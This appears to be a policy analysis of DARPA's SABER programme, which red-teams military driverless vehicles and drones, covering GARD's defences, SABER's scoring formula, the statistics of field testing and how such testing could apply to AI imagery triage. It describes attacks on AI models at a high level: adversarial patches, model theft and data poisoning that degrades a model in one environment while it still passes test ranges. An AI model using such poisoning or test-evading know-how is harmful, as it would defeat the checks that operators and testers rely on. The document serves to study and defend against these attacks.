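Analysts can catch some of a detector's errors once it is in use. Testing should find errors earlier, but the Pentagon has had no established way to test its AI systems against deliberate attacks. According to DARPA's *SABER*, attacks on AI shown in laboratories "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown".

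SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a two-year programme in which a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, tries to defeat driverless vehicles and drones in the field. The contracts began in February 2026, and no results appear to be public.

### From GARD's defences to SABER's attacks

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), concentrated on defences. When the programme launched, DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* adds that new attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model and were getting better at defeating defences.

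GARD's researchers built a testbed called Armory, which tests a defence against known attacks and lets users alter the scenario to see whether the defence still works. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme (DARPA, 2021). The library covers evasion and poisoning, as well as attacks that copy a model or reveal what was in its training data.

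DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes DARPA official Turek as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and digital noise. A year later, DARPA justified SABER by saying that nobody knew how well such attacks worked in the field. Both statements can be true, but if so, GARD's defences had been shown to work mainly against attacks whose effectiveness in the field was unknown.

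DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explains why laboratory results may not carry over to the field. Researchers often give the attacker white-box access and complete control of the input, but a real opponent could not count on having either. DARPA therefore treats the published attack success rates as an upper bound.

That bound applies only to each attack on its own. An intruder who stole a drone's model and then used it to compute an adversarial patch might do more harm than one who could do only one of the two. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that such combinations have not been fully explored.

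### The two exercises

SABER's plan has two exercises of nine months each, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | drive itself to a destination | complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | cameras, thermal, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | cameras, perhaps thermal |
| The red team tries to reduce | average speed | share of missions completed |
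| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise consists of four experiments, held in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each lasts at least a week. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline, and in the other three it adds tools that contractors have built for the programme.

The red team may use printed patterns, computed attacks, hacking and electronic interference, but the attack has to work through the AI. For example, the team may hack into the vehicle and change its model so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would also work on a vehicle without AI.

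Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points where an opponent could interfere, from the scenery in training images to the feed carrying sensor data to the finished model. In an interview in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". The exercises include a working system for retraining the models, so the red team can try to poison it. DARPA's call includes the example of an intruder who corrupts the training data so that the model performs badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges.

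The call for proposals said the red team would start without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) later said the exercises would compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The FAQ does not define "hidden-box", but it presumably means that the attackers cannot even submit test inputs.

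Comparing attacks made with different levels of access to the model could show how much protection secrecy gives. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed when the red team has a copy of the model but barely slows it otherwise, an army should be very worried about captured drones. If the attack works equally well without a copy, keeping the model secret gives little protection against it.

Improving the vehicles' defences is outside SABER's scope, although DARPA says that the red team will share its findings with their developers.

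### What the red team's score measures

DARPA scores the red team with a formula for its effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. The score should rise by 10% over the baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

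Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour and a first attack slows it to 16, so that P is 0.8. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the red team could reach the 40% target in very different ways:

| | Speed under attack | Time | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 km/h | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.54 |
| A more damaging attack | 8.6 km/h | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.15 |
| The same damage, faster and cheaper | 16 km/h | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.15 |

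Both improvements matter in a war, since an opponent can use an attack more often if it needs fewer resources. But a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will get through needs to know its speed, which can't be read from the combined score. Bastian also calls the inverse of the score a proxy for operational risk. The inverse falls as the attack does more damage, so a low number would mean a high risk.

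A rising score would not prove that the new tools work, either. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with these tools can assess AI systems better than a team without them, but the red team will also get to know the vehicle over nine months and might improve by 40% through practice alone. A second team that kept using the old tools would help separate the two effects, but DARPA's plan doesn't mention one.

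### Contracts and progress

At least three companies have SABER contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, for which DARPA received 51 bids. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received $3.9 million and that more awards may follow. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. It is developing physical attacks and will take part in the field tests.

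DARPA had planned to start in November 2025. Based on Lockheed's start date of 1 February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. If the schedule has held, the red team could have attacked the ground vehicle three times by the end of November 2026, but Kitware's later start suggests that the schedule may have slipped.

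The results may never appear in full. SABER involves secret work, and its contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

### What carries over to searching imagery

DARPA says SABER's exercises should represent tasks including surveillance, reconnaissance and target recognition, but the programme does not test AI triage itself. The drone exercise is the closer match to triage because a reconnaissance drone has to recognise objects from the air. If a printed pattern or a poisoned training set defeats the drone, the same kind of attack should be tested against a detector that searches drone video.

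Satellite triage has less in common with the exercises. The drones fly much lower than a satellite, so their cameras record patterns that would look blurred from orbit. Neither exercise uses satellite radar images or ships' position reports. SABER also leaves out generative AI, so it won't test the language-model assistants that summarise detections for Maven's users.

Testing triage would also require different measures. Testers can easily see a vehicle slow down or a drone fail its mission, but a detector that misses a launcher gives them nothing to see. P could be the number of real targets an analyst confirms in a fixed time under attack, divided by the number she confirms in the same time under normal conditions.

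In the earlier example of a million image tiles with 100 launchers, an analyst who spends ten seconds on each flag can open 1,080 flags in three hours. Assume that she recognises every launcher she sees and that the confidence scores don't help her choose:

| | Flags in the queue | Launchers among them | Launchers confirmed in three hours | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 1,090 | 90 | about 89 | 1 |
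| Attack hides launchers | about 1,030 | 30 | 30 | 0.34 |
| Attack adds false alarms | about 10,090 | 90 | about 10 | 0.11 |

By this measure, flooding the queue does more harm than hiding two-thirds of the launchers. Testing the detector alone would show 90% recall for the flooded system and might not reveal the problem.

### Five kinds of test

SABER's exercises come at the most realistic end of a range of tests. The cheaper ones reveal different failures:

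| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | a model that memorised its training pictures | unfamiliar surroundings, deliberate deception |
| Places and seasons absent from training | trouble with snow, jungle or a new viewing angle | deliberate deception |
| Simulated attack | weakness to computed patterns, false echoes or poisoned labels | whether the attack survives printing, distance and weather |
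| Physical attack | whether real nets, decoys or patches fool the real sensor | an opponent who adapts, analysts under pressure |
| Operational test with a free-playing opponent | combined attacks, an overloaded queue, analysts who accept false flags | usually, the exact cause |

A more realistic test can show that a classifier is less reliable, or an attack less effective, than simpler tests suggested. Radar classifiers did far worse in scenes absent from their training, so a buyer who tested them only in familiar scenes would overrate them. A buyer might also overrate the opponent by testing only simulated attacks, since adversarial patches that worked in simulation failed in the desert.

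In a free-play test, the opponent chooses the attack and can change it after seeing the result. To test triage this way, an army could place launchers on a large range and let their crews hide them however they liked, while analysts worked through the detector's flags at their normal pace. Because the testers would know where every launcher was, they could count the ones the detector failed to flag.

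The simpler tests are still useful after a failure in the field, when many things have changed at once. If analysts miss a launcher under a net at dusk, the cause could be the net, the light or their workload. Running the detector on pictures of the same launcher at noon and at dusk, with and without the net, would help tell these causes apart.

Bastian compares AI testing with the Pentagon's tests of ordinary cybersecurity, which have six stages, from understanding the security requirements to an attack by a red team. He says the Pentagon had rough versions of the first three stages for AI and nothing for the other three. It also had no test ranges for AI red teams and no rules for certifying them.

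### What 60 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a detector finds all 60 launchers in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is:

chance of no misses in n trials = (1 − p)^n

A detector that misses 5% of launchers would find all 60 about 4.6% of the time. If a detector finds all 60, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate, calculated as for the printed decal earlier, is 4.9%. At that miss rate, a perfect result would have a 5% chance. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the limit.

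| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7%. The testers would need 93 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back below 5%.

These limits assume that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve in a week on one range. Ten flights on the same day share the same weather, light and launcher positions. Statisticians allow for this with a rough correction:

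effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and r, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how alike the results within a group are. If the testers fly ten trials a day for six days and r is 0.5, the 60 trials give about as much information as 11 independent trials. The limit on the miss rate is then about 24% instead of 4.9%.

Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If the 60 launchers were spread evenly over six kinds of terrain, there were only ten in each, and the limit for any one kind is 26%. An opponent who learns that the detector struggles at the edge of a wood will park its launchers there. If nobody tested the detector in snow, the result sets no limit on how often it fails there.

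A red team deals with part of this problem by looking for the worst conditions, but its results then don't estimate how often the system will fail. If it defeats a detector in three attempts out of ten, the detector won't necessarily miss 30% of launchers in a war. The test proves that the weakness exists, and SABER's records of time and cost could also show how hard it was to find, which is probably more useful than a percentage.

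### Who tests triage systems

Several offices share responsibility for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent office for tests with real users in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), which describes DARPA's work on defences, shows the office's early interest in this field. DARPA lists DOT&E, US Cyber Command and an Army organisation for simulation and training among those that should take over SABER's methods. But the Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff in 2025, and a red-team exercise needs many people.

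The Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, received some of GARD's tools, which are better suited to simulated attacks than to field tests. According to DefenseScoop, the office's purpose was to speed up AI adoption, and it has since taken over Maven. It therefore has an interest in favourable test results, which is a good reason for an independent office to check them.

The NGA has its own process for accrediting imagery models. Pierson says training images must meet standards for origin, consistency and reliability. For targeting, the agency must also validate a model's output across sensors, conditions and time. These requirements directly address distribution shift. Pierson says people also expect AI to withstand manipulation, but she doesn't describe a test against an opponent. It is unclear how the agency's standards apply to Maven now that another office oversees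 it.

According to Pierson, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats speed, integration into operations and accountable execution as decisive.

### Fielding early or testing first

Pierson argues that the United States has plenty of oversight but too few systems in use. She says the approval process freezes a model once it passes, so the model goes out of date as opponents adapt. She would give every project a military sponsor, criteria for moving into regular use, and a date on which it ends if it has not met them. Approval would cover retraining and monitoring in advance, so an updated model would not have to restart the process.

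Maven's experience in Ukraine partly supports her view, because a long test programme in Nevada would not have supplied the wartime images its detectors needed.

In his slides, Bastian describes the opposite danger, that armies already use AI weapons, such as drones and gun turrets in Ukraine, "without knowing the risks". He and Pierson partly agree, because she also wants shared facilities for testing models across sensors and on difficult cases. But she would put fielding first, while Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the Army should not deploy driverless vehicles on a large scale until red teams had thoroughly tested them.

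Developers learn from early fielding only if they find out about the failures. A driverless truck in a ditch is an obvious failure. Maven's operators in Somalia quickly noticed the flickering false boxes, but nobody could have counted the people the detectors missed. The case for early fielding is therefore weaker for triage than for vehicles, unless somebody keeps searching for missed targets.

Pierson's proposal to make manual scanning the exception would remove much of that search. Random checks could replace some of it, but at the base rate in the million-tile example, people would have to scan for nearly 1,700 hours to find 60 launchers. A few flights over a test range with 60 parked launchers could record as many, but only in that range's conditions.

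Frequent retraining is a further difficulty because 60 clean trials apply only to the version tested. Developers who release a new model every week can't repeat a field exercise each time, but they can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and see where they disagree. Suppose the old version finds 900 of 1,000 launchers and the new one finds 910. The new version might have found 50 that the old one missed and missed 40 that the old one found. If most of those 40 were in snow, an army about to fight in winter should keep the old version.
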